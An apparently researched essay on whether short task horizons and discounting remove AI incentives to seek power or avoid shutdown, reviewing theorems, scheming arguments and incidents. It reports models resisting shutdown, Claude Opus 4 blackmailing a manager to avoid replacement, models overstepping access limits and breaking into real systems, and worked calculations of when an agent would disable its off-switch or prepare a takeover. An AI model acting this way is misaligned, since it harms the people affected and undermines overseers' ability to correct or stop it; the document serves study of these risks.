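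- **What survives an episode.** List the files, messages, notes and changes in users' behaviour that remain when an episode ends. An agent can use any of these to affect later episodes.
- **Selection.** Find out how the team chooses between versions of the agent and between training settings. If it compares their total reward over many episodes, it may favour agents that prepare for later ones.
- **The source of approval.** Record what the overseer had seen before scoring each step. If a model does the scoring, check whether it learned to do so from final results.
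- **Reasons for approval.** Ask the overseer to explain some of the highest scores. "The forecast was high" is not an adequate reason.
- **An independent measure of success.** Compare the recorded reward with a measure that training never uses. Be suspicious if the first rises while the second falls.
- **Irrelevant facts.** Change something that should not affect the agent's decisions and see whether they change, even if the monitor has reported nothing.
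- **Competence.** Report how often the agent does the job properly as well as how often it cheats.
- **Hidden long-term incentives.** Run the complete training system, including any selection, on the cooperate-or-defect test. Repeat it many times, because Q-learning passed in two of its five runs.
- **Existing cheats.** Start with an agent that already cheats and see whether training removes the behaviour.
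- **The reason for the horizon.** Ask why the team chose its γ and episode length. If the reason was limited data or computing power, repeat these checks whenever either increases.

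## Judging whether a short task removes the incentive

Most AI systems work on tasks that end, such as a chatbot answering a question or a coding agent repairing a program. A short task removes the incentive to gain extra resources or stay switched on only if power would not help the system before the task ends, its objective does not depend on anything that happens afterwards, and the task is not part of a longer series of tasks.

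### What pays off before the deadline

Suppose the robot at the dock has a task of H steps, where rewards up to step H count in full and later rewards count for nothing. As in the discounted version, if the robot leaves, it passes through ℓ corridor states and then chooses one of n permanent rooms. Rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

If the robot switches itself off, it collects X at every step, or HX in all. If it leaves, and H is greater than ℓ, it collects Y₁ + … + Y_ℓ along the corridor and then the best room's reward, M, for the remaining H − ℓ steps. Dividing both totals by H gives X for switching off and

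W = (Y₁ + … + Y_ℓ)/H + (1 − ℓ/H) · M

for leaving. As before, the share of reward functions that favour leaving is the average value of W:

share that favour staying on = ½ · ℓ/H + (1 − ℓ/H) · n/(n + 1).

With H = 20, ℓ = 10 and n = 10, the share is about 0.70. If H is at most ℓ, the task ends before the robot can benefit from a room, and the share is exactly one half. The table gives the shares for ten rooms.

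| Corridor states, ℓ | H = 10 | H = 20 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

For a given number of rooms, only the ratio of ℓ to H matters. A 100-step task is short if the useful options are 100 steps away and long if they are one step away, so whether a task counts as short depends on how quickly power becomes useful in it.

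A deadline removes more of the general incentive than a discount rate with the same nominal horizon. At γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 steps, and the share for options ten steps away is 0.74, compared with 0.70 under a 20-step deadline. For options 20 steps away, it is 0.65 compared with 0.50. This holds at every delay, because 1 − ℓ/H is never greater than (1 − 1/H)^ℓ. Like a short training episode, a deadline also removes the incentive for any exploit whose reward comes after it, however large the reward. But rewards just before the deadline count for more than they would with discounting. A reward at step 19 keeps its full value under the deadline and only 38% of it at γ = 0.95.

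The incentive also fades as the task goes on. In a 100-step task with options ten steps away, the share is 0.87 at the start, 0.70 with 20 steps left and 0.5 during the last ten. This assumes the robot cannot move the deadline. If it could get a 20-step task extended to 40 steps, the share for options ten steps away would rise from 0.70 to 0.81, and the extension would be worth seeking.

The formula averages over goals, including many for which being off is a good outcome, but people usually give an AI system a goal that it cannot achieve while off. Suppose an agent earns one point for each problem it solves, needs five minutes per problem and has an hour left. Its operator will switch it off after the next problem, and it could disable the switch in ten minutes. If it complies, it earns one point. If it disables the switch first, it has 50 minutes left and earns ten. Complying earns more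 points only when less than 15 minutes remain.

Resources work in a similar way. Suppose a detour of a minutes gives the agent a tool that makes it s times faster. The detour is worthwhile when s(H − a) is greater than H, which means

H > a · s/(s − 1).

A ten-minute detour to get a tool that doubles the agent's speed saves time on any task that would otherwise take more than 20 minutes. If the tool makes the agent ten times faster, the threshold falls to about 11 minutes. If the agent can get the speed-doubling tool in one minute instead of ten, the threshold falls from 20 minutes to two. The faster agents can gain resources, the shorter a task has to be to remove the incentive.

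A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes no assumption about how far ahead an agent looks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) presents it with an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave the button alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, even if only because it wants to finish a ten-minute job, it will reliably choose prevention. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the theorem reject this assumption. An agent that objected to tampering itself could prefer to finish its job and still leave the button alone.

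### Goals that outlast the task

In the formula, H is the length of time over which the agent values rewards. It equals the length of the task only if the agent's goal ends with the task. Four quantities are easy to confuse here, and they can all differ for the same system.

| Quantity | What determines it | Possible values for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training discount rate | The developer's setting for γ | 1 per token |
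| Episode length | The stretch over which training adds up reward | One attempt at a repair, up to two hours |
| Task length | The user's request | 20 minutes |
| Horizon of the learned goal | Whatever training happened to instil | Until the tests pass, or for as long as anyone uses the program |

A developer can look up the training discount rate and the episode length, and a user knows the task, but nobody can look up the horizon of the learned goal. For a 20-step task with ten options 100 steps away, the share of goals that favour staying on is 0.50 if goals end with the task. If they extend over 1,000 steps and the robot can keep running after the task, the share is 0.87. In the second case, the short task leaves the robot's motive to secure its future intact, but gives it only 20 steps in which to do so.

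Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* discusses how a model could come to have such a goal, and begins with two meanings of "episode". The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training pushes a model to improve its results. The *intuitive episode* is whatever looks like a natural unit, such as one game or one conversation. The incentivized episode can be longer than the intuitive one when training rewards effects that carry over from one conversation to the next, so training on separate conversations doesn't prove that the incentive is short-term.

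One argument for expecting goals that outlast the episode is that goals do not normally have end dates. A model rewarded for writing working code may come to value working code, and "working code before this episode ends" is a more specific goal that training would have to teach it. Both goals lead to the same actions whenever good work now does not conflict with good work later, so training does little to favor either one in those cases.

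Carlsmith also describes a route to long-term goals that depends on the model understanding its own training. A model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to score well, because good scores may protect the goal from modification and give the model influence later. If training happens to produce such a goal, the model may score better as a result, and training would then reinforce the goal.

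The main argument against a model developing a lasting goal is that training penalises any sacrifice of reward within the episode for the sake of something later. A developer can also try to expose such sacrifices, for example by penalising a model that refuses to press Xu and Hubinger's button, which gives reward now but takes away more later. This should work if the model does not know it is in training, but a model that knows can press the button and keep its goal. A lot therefore depends on whether the lasting goal or the understanding of training develops first. A model that schemes also uses some of its reasoning on plans that earn nothing in the current episode, which is a disadvantage if training rewards efficiency.

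In 2023, Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25%, given ordinary training methods and models that are goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme. This is a personal estimate, and neither side's arguments are enough to derive a number. But the arguments show why short training episodes protect less than they appear to. Short episodes remove the reward for long-term planning, but they rarely test whether the model's goal has a time limit.

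### What models choose when asked about time

Researchers have tried to measure how patient language models are by asking them to choose between a small gain soon and a larger one later. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used a language model to write large sets of test questions, including some of this kind. They reported signs that a stated preference for the later gain increased with model size or with training on human feedback. The models they tested are now several generations old.

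Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between money now and larger sums later in *Utility Engineering* (2025). As models grew larger, their choices came closer to a *hyperbolic* curve, which psychologists also use to describe people. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward A after a delay of D days has a present value of

A/(1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. A low k means patience, just as a high γ does.

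No single γ matches this curve. With k = 0.013, the equivalent daily γ is 0.987 for the first day of delay and 0.998 after a year. Preferences can therefore reverse as time passes. An agent with this k prefers $50 now to $100 in 100 days, since the $100 is worth about $43 today. If both payments come 100 days later, it prefers the $100, which is then worth $28 today compared with $22 for the $50. With a constant γ, delaying both payments equally never changes which one the agent prefers. The power-seeking theorems assume a constant γ, so a measured k cannot simply replace it.

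In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard 27-question survey that offers a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The models' discount rates (k) were below 0.005, three to eight times lower than the human figure of about 0.013. A reward loses half its value in 77 days at the human rate and in 200 days at a rate of 0.005.

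However, the models' patience changed when they reasoned in writing before answering. A model with 4 billion parameters became more impatient, and one with 8 billion became more patient. A system's time preference may therefore depend on how it is run, and a test in one mode is poor evidence of its preference in another.

The same researchers tested whether models respect a deadline. In 960 prompts about investments, a model could choose $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts added a deadline one to five years away, too soon for the larger sum to arrive, so only the six-month option made sense.

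Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small open model that was the study's main subject, chose the impossible option about half the time. Its answers depended on the order of the options, and the size of the larger sum made almost no difference. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose coherently in 95% to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so by following a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

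This matters for short tasks because a deadline protects people only if the system takes it into account. A model that ignores the deadline when comparing investments may also ignore it when deciding whether something is worth acquiring. The strongest models are much better at accounting for deadlines, so a deadline gives more protection with them, but they are also better at finding ways to benefit from power before the deadline.

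Rios-Sialer and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the activity in one of the Qwen model's layers, and it could tell short-term from long-term content with 99% accuracy. Adding a fixed pattern to the activity in an earlier layer multiplied the odds that the model would favour a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger interventions degraded its writing. The researchers suggest that developers could eventually monitor time preferences this way while a system runs, but they studied one small model and mostly one type of financial choice.

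These answers may be a poor guide to how the models would act. The models received no money and had no use for it. A model that gives a patient answer may be repeating financial advice from its training text or predicting what a sensible adviser would recommend. Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models' choices are coherent enough to reveal values beyond such repeated biases. In the later study, however, option order and written reasoning affected the answers, which suggests that at least some models have no settled preference.

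The surveys also measure discounting over delays much longer than most tasks. Even at the human value of k, a reward loses less than 2% of its value over 34 hours. A system's answer to a question about next year, whether patient or impatient, doesn't indicate that it discounts rewards over a single afternoon.

### When short tasks join up

A short task can be part of a longer one. Suppose an agent keeps a website running. Every hour it starts afresh, reads the notes from its previous run, works and writes new notes. If the notes contain a goal with no end date, 50 runs of 20 steps amount to one task of 1,000 steps. For ten options 100 steps away, that increase from 20 to 1,000 steps raises the share of reward functions that favour staying on from 0.50 to 0.87.

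An agent has a reason to prepare for later runs only if its gains, such as money, files or access, survive the end of a run and it pursues the same goal in a later run. Memory can preserve both the gains and the goal. An agent that pursues only the current request has no reason to prepare for the next run, even if its gains survive, and one that keeps its goal but loses its gains has to start again each run.

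Resources can accumulate even when no run prepares for another. An agent might open an account because its task needs one and then leave it open. After a thousand tasks there may be hundreds of open accounts, and a later run could use them. Repetition also makes rare behaviour likely to occur at least once. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something harmful in each run, the chance that it does so at least once in a thousand independent runs is about 63%.

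In teams, one agent can hold the long-term goal and give short tasks to others. A worker that someone asks to obtain more computing power has no need for an incentive of its own, because gaining power is its assignment. The coordinating agent is then the one whose horizon matters. Teams can also shorten the delay before an option pays. If ten agents can divide 100 steps of preparation equally, the delay falls to ten steps, and under a 20-step deadline the share rises from 0.50 to 0.70. (This assumes that the work divides cleanly and that the agents share a goal.)

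There is little evidence that real systems join tasks together in pursuit of power. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a more limited link between runs of a test that involves finding obscure information on the web. Some shopping websites turn search queries into permanent pages, so one agent's searches left traces that later agents could find. Anthropic also discusses how working in teams amplified the problem of agents reaching answers in unintended ways. The traces were by-products, and nobody has shown that an agent left them on purpose, but they could carry information between runs in a way that a developer probably would not have listed as memory.

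### How models behave when something blocks the task

Experiments and incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how language models act when something blocks them from finishing a task. A model has an *instrumental motive* if it avoids shutdown or gains resources because doing so helps it achieve a goal. *Persistence* here means a simpler habit of working around obstacles. Both often lead to the same action, so distinguishing them requires evidence of how the model behaves when the situation changes.

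The most detailed shutdown experiment, which Thorstad reviews at length, is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

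Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told models to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that models should comply even if this interrupted the task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

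An interpretability team at Google DeepMind then studied the same set-up with three leading models. The models stopped resisting when the instructions explained that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. They also stopped when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them, which ought to alarm a system concerned for its own survival. When the team asked models to shut down only after finishing the problems, they complied every time. The finite-task calculation gives the same result for an agent whose goal ends with the task, because once the last problem is done, nothing before the deadline depends on staying on.

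The DeepMind team concluded that the models were trying to complete what they took to be their main task, and that the instructions had not made clear which request took priority. In their written reasoning, the models often considered whether the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle. On that reading, their behavior came from misunderstanding the task rather than from a drive to survive.

Other researchers think this explanation still describes what theories of instrumental motives predict, because the model sees that shutdown would stop it from finishing and acts to prevent it. The goal came from a prompt, but the theories apply whatever the goal's source. These researchers think clear instructions work because current models give them more weight than the task, and that each instruction blocks only the behaviour it mentions. The two sides agree about most of the observations but disagree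 about whether a motive that a sentence in the prompt can override is a serious warning about later systems.

Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when its owner asks. The dog does want to eat it, but also has a preference about what to do once someone has asked. Most of the models likewise complied once the request was clear, but Grok 4 often did not.

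Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about the experiment: nothing harmful depended on the models' actions, it was one study of one task, the resistance came mostly from one of the thirteen models, and further clarification stopped it. The third reason applies only when the prompt tells models to comply. Without that instruction, three models from two companies resisted in almost every run, and users do not usually tell a system in advance how to treat an interruption. The experiment is decent evidence that a model may resist shutdown to finish a short task, but almost no evidence that models care what happens to them later.

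A scenario that Anthropic tested in 2025 is harder to explain by persistence. A model working as an email assistant at a fictional company discovered that a manager planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the manager cancelled the shutdown. Most models still resorted to blackmail in a variation where the researchers gave them no explicit goal and said that the replacement system would have the same priorities.

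In that variation, some models cited self-preservation, some argued that their removal would be bad for the company, and some distrusted the claim about the replacement. Models may also have suspected a test or followed the obvious direction of the story, since the scenario contained little besides a threat and a secret. Even so, the variation remains the best evidence from short tasks of a motive to stay on that does not come from the assignment. Anthropic later reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in the original blackmail tests.

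Real work has produced more ordinary cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude models:

- using a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web tool

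Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It classified most of the cases as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

That label fits actions such as shortening a link. Using a token to reach restricted data is closer to the instrumental pattern because the model gained access it did not have before, although the access served its task. One form submission fits neither description well. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip gave the model no resources and removed no obstacle. The model's failure to distinguish an exercise from a real report explains the tip better than any interest in power does.

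Anthropic suggests two causes for such behaviour. Training sometimes rewards a model for exploiting a loophole, and the model may then exploit loopholes elsewhere. Some task descriptions also failed to state which systems and actions were allowed. Under either explanation, a model would break rules on a task of any length, since neither cause depends on the value of the future.

More serious incidents came from cybersecurity exercises. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems while trying to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. Each run involved a single copy of a model and lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

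In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a harmful software package and needed an email account to do it. Registering an account required a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service and published the package. The model looked for money to complete an intermediate step in one bounded task. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases of goals beyond the assigned exercise, attempts to evade oversight, or coordination between agents. The search for money can therefore be explained without a long-term goal, and a deadline after the exercise would not have discouraged it.

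Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and its actions would be less alarming if it believed this. Anthropic first accepted this explanation and later withdrew it. Researchers restarted the model from points in the recorded run and added evidence that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whichever way let it continue. A model's own account of its motives is therefore weak evidence, whether it mentions a simulation or self-preservation.

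Another of the four cases is evidence against a survival motive. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise, found that it could not, and then broke into outside systems. Anthropic has done only a preliminary review of this run, but a model that tries to stop and attacks when it can't is not protecting its own continued operation. It may have been under pressure to continue because the set-up offered no exit.

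Such behaviour can be common within a given test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access. By contrast, Anthropic found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about when it searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work. Its first scan had flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. The rate depends heavily on the kind of task and the safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one safeguard, a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

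None of these cases directly tested whether a model has a goal that outlasts the task. A researcher could test this by offering a model something useless for its current assignment but valuable later, such as access that remains open after the run ends. A model that was only being persistent, or whose instrumental motive ended with the task, would have no reason to take it. If models regularly took it, even after clear instructions about the limits of the job, that would be evidence that they have a longer horizon than the task requires.

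## Weighing the claim that long-horizon optimisation drives the risk

Many AI safety researchers think that the most dangerous AI systems will be those that optimise for results far in the future. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that optimises over a long horizon gains more from power than one that optimises over a short horizon.
2. Capable systems that seek power endanger people.
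3. Developers will build capable systems with long horizons unless something stops them.
4. Therefore, the horizon over which systems optimise is one of the main levers on the risk.

The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. Shortening the horizon helps only if short-horizon systems are much safer at the same level of ability and useful enough that people will accept them as a substitute.

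### A proposal to ban long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turned this argument into a policy proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). The proposal concerns *long-term planning agents*, which make plans and rank them by estimating how well each would promote a given goal over a long period.

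A reinforcement learning agent that plans for the long term has a reason to remove people from the loop if it gets the chance, because people can withhold its reward or change its goal. Cohen and colleagues argue that any agent that plans for the long term has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not it was trained with reinforcement learning.

Cohen and colleagues think that tests of a sufficiently capable agent are unlikely to reveal such behaviour. An agent that can recognise a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over, and a test that gives the agent a real opportunity to escape is dangerous. The researchers therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The article's abstract lists mandatory reporting and production controls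 among the proposed rules.

This definition depends on how an agent ranks plans, so a developer could not avoid the ban just by lowering γ. That is sensible, because a greedy agent acts like a patient one if its immediate rewards contain long-term forecasts. BoMAI, a sealed-episode agent that Michael Cohen had earlier helped design, would fall outside the ban because it counts only the current episode's rewards. The ban would be hard to enforce on a model that developers train on short tasks but that accidentally acquires a lasting goal, because a regulator would not know that the ban applied.

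*Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes basing the rules on the sequences of actions an agent carries out autonomously, which a regulator could observe more easily than the agent's goal. However, a long sequence can serve a harmless goal that ends with the task, and a short one can do serious damage.

### How much patience power requires

The first premise holds in the robot's world, where the general incentive to keep options open is multiplied by γ^ℓ when the options are ℓ steps away. But this factor depends on the delay as much as on γ, so even a short-sighted agent can still have an incentive to gain power if it can do so quickly. The table shows how much of the incentive remains at four daily discount rates.

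| γ per day | Effective horizon | Power takes one hour | One day | 30 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 days | 97% | 50% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 days | 99.6% | 90% | 4% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 days | almost 100% | 99% | 74% | 3% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | almost 100% | 99.9% | 97% | 69% |

The discount rate makes an enormous difference when power takes a year to gain, but almost none when it takes an hour.

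More capable systems move towards the left of the table. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Suppose a plan for gaining power would take a skilled person 30 days, and an agent can carry it out five times faster. The delay falls to six days, and at γ = 0.9 per day the remaining incentive rises from 4% to 53%. This assumes that every part of the plan speeds up, which is unlikely if the agent has to wait for other people.

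A designer who wants to remove 95% of the incentive to seek power has to keep the effective horizon below about a third of the time it takes to gain that power. If that time falls from a year to a week, the longest acceptable horizon falls from about four months to just over two days.

Shortening the horizon sacrifices little if useful work speeds up by the same factor, but some useful work doesn't. A drug trial takes as long as the patients take to respond, while breaking into a computer network may take minutes, so any horizon long enough for the trial also leaves time for the break-in.

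Patience still matters when power comes quickly but at a cost, since a cost that deters most short-sighted agents deters hardly any farsighted ones.

### Haste

A short horizon also weakens an agent's reasons to be careful. Suppose an agent's reward function penalises harm to people, and a shortcut earns 1 point immediately but causes harm that loses the agent 10 points 20 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the agent discounts the later loss to 8.2 points and avoids the shortcut. Below about γ = 0.89, it discounts the loss to less than 1 point and takes the shortcut. A short-sighted agent discounts later punishment in the same way, so audits and investigations deter it less.

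The effect on attempts to seize power is mixed. Suppose an agent earns 0.2 points per step from its ordinary work. If it seized control, it would earn 1 point per step from then on, but a failed attempt would shut it down permanently, with no further reward. An immediate attempt has a 30% chance of success. If the agent first spends 50 steps preparing, earning nothing in that time, the chance rises to 90%.

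Multiplying each discounted total by 1 − γ makes the options easier to compare. Ordinary work is then worth 0.2, an immediate attempt 0.3, and preparation followed by an attempt 0.9 × γ^50. At γ = 0.99, preparation is worth 0.54, so the agent prepares and then succeeds nine times out of ten. At γ = 0.9, preparation is worth only 0.005, so the agent tries at once and fails seven times out of ten.

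If an immediate attempt has only a 10% chance of success, the agent with γ = 0.9 keeps working honestly, while the one with γ = 0.99 still prepares to take over. A low discount rate therefore removes the incentive for long preparation, but it may lead the agent to make an early attempt instead. That is probably better for people, since early attempts are more likely to fail and to serve as a warning. But a failed attempt can also do harm, and it is useful as a warning only if somebody acts on it.

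AI systems can cause harm without planning to gain power. For example, the Claude models that broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises were recklessly pursuing a bounded task, and a shorter horizon might not have stopped them.

### From valuing power to endangering people

The second premise is where the power-seeking theorems give the least help. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims:

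- Power would help an agent achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future, with catastrophic results.

Each claim is much stronger than the one before. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because he also cares about things like fairness and the welfare of others. An argument about catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack such scruples or override them.

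The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they did not prove it. Thorstad points out that resistance to shutdown mostly matters later in the argument, where it helps explain why people could not easily stop a system that was already trying to take over. It does not explain why a system would try. An agent with a great deal of POWER can also use it to shut itself down, if it values shutdown most.

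Keeping options open may even be a reason to leave people in charge of their own lives. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could close off an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad raises similar objections to an earlier model that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. The model divides the universe into regions. An agent moves resources between them and adds up the value of every region over a fixed number of steps, with no discounting. The agent strips a region it doesn't care about whenever doing so yields a net gain in resources that it can use elsewhere. It strips even a region it cares about when the gain elsewhere is larger than the loss.

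In one version of the model, the agent gives each region a weight. Thorstad observes that these weights presumably come from the designers. If designers give a large weight to the region where people live, the agent moves resources into that region instead of out of it.

Adding a discount rate to the model separates the effect of the horizon from the effect of the weights. Suppose that stripping the human region costs the agent c points per step from the next step onward, and brings in g points per step elsewhere after a further delay of k steps. Stripping the region is worthwhile when

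γ^k · g > c.

If g is twice c, the agent strips the region at any γ above 0.5 when k is 1, above about 0.93 when k is 10, and above about 0.993 when k is 100. If g is no larger than c, the agent leaves the region alone at every discount rate. So in this model, a long horizon is dangerous only when the agent gives people too little weight, and a designer who got the weights right would not need to limit the horizon.

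The main disagreement is over whether designers can do that. Thorstad accepts that it might be difficult but says this needs a separate argument. The theorems assume almost nothing about designers, and the agents in them have no moral understanding, whereas existing language models can reproduce many human moral judgements. Thorstad also finds it odd to suppose that a system could outwit humanity yet be simple enough for a basic reinforcement learning model to describe.

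Turner and Prasad Tadepalli offered a partial answer in 2022. They speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, so most settings would still produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond what they proved.

Other researchers defend the second premise without the theorems. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. *The Problem* argues that such systems would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), judged in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were fairly well aligned,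 but remained very worried about future ones.

Thorstad's criticism convincingly shows what the theorems leave unproved. It doesn't show that the second premise is false, and it doesn't rule out these less formal arguments. But anyone who relies on those arguments has to defend a claim about how training shapes goals, and calculations with γ can't settle that claim.

### Whether short-horizon systems could do the work

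In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that a system with long-term goals would have a decisive advantage over people who use short-horizon systems. They argue that extra computing ability helps less the further ahead one has to predict. A sophisticated weather model is much better than a simple rule at predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a particular day next year both can do little more than give the seasonal average. The same may be true of long-term strategy in business and politics.

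If so, people could set the long-term direction themselves and use AI for tasks with quick feedback, such as writing code, analysing data or finding flaws in a plan. A rival system with long-term goals would be no better at these tasks than people using AI, and only slightly better at strategy. Barak and Edelman present their claims only as more likely true than false.

Recent evidence partly supports them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article also explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. However, these results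 concern judgement more than plan length and may not hold for later models.

The argument is weakest if an AI system can gain power quickly. If the system needs a year, people have time to notice and respond with their own AI tools. If it needs an hour, the contest takes place over the short horizon where Barak and Edelman expect AI to be much better than people. Their argument then depends on people letting defensive systems act without waiting for human approval.

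Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, made a related case in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a component, another might test it and a third might look for safety problems. Together they could do everything people want from a superintelligent agent, including developing new services, although none of them would have a long-term goal. For example, a planning service could write a ten-year plan for its users without having a goal of getting it carried out.

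The usual reply is economic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen had already argued that systems that act on their own will outcompete those that only advise, because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step and can learn which data to collect and which calculations to run. A company with faster rivals would then be tempted to connect its services into a loop that pursues a lasting objective. Such a loop can have a long horizon even when every service in it has a short one, much as a series of short tasks can.

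Both sides could be right about different kinds of work. Translating a document or repairing a program fits Drexler's description well. Running a company for five years is harder to divide into separate tasks, because today's decision depends on what the same manager intends to do later. MONA is one attempt to do such work without long-horizon training, but it needs an overseer who can judge the steps.

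Developers do not have to build the most far-sighted systems they can. Cotra (September 2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. This is evidence against a strong form of the third premise, that competition makes restraint impossible. But slowing training is a much smaller step than giving up long-horizon systems, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate long projects.

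### How long a task AI systems can complete

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of progress towards longer tasks. METR has skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the times of successful attempts to estimate how long each task takes a person. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

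METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Later figures are much higher. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week,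 and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year.

| Model | METR's measurement published | Length of task, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

Models can do even longer tasks in some areas. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) cites MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Agents completed MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

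The trend is more certain than the individual figures. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the earlier set contained few tasks long enough to challenge it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

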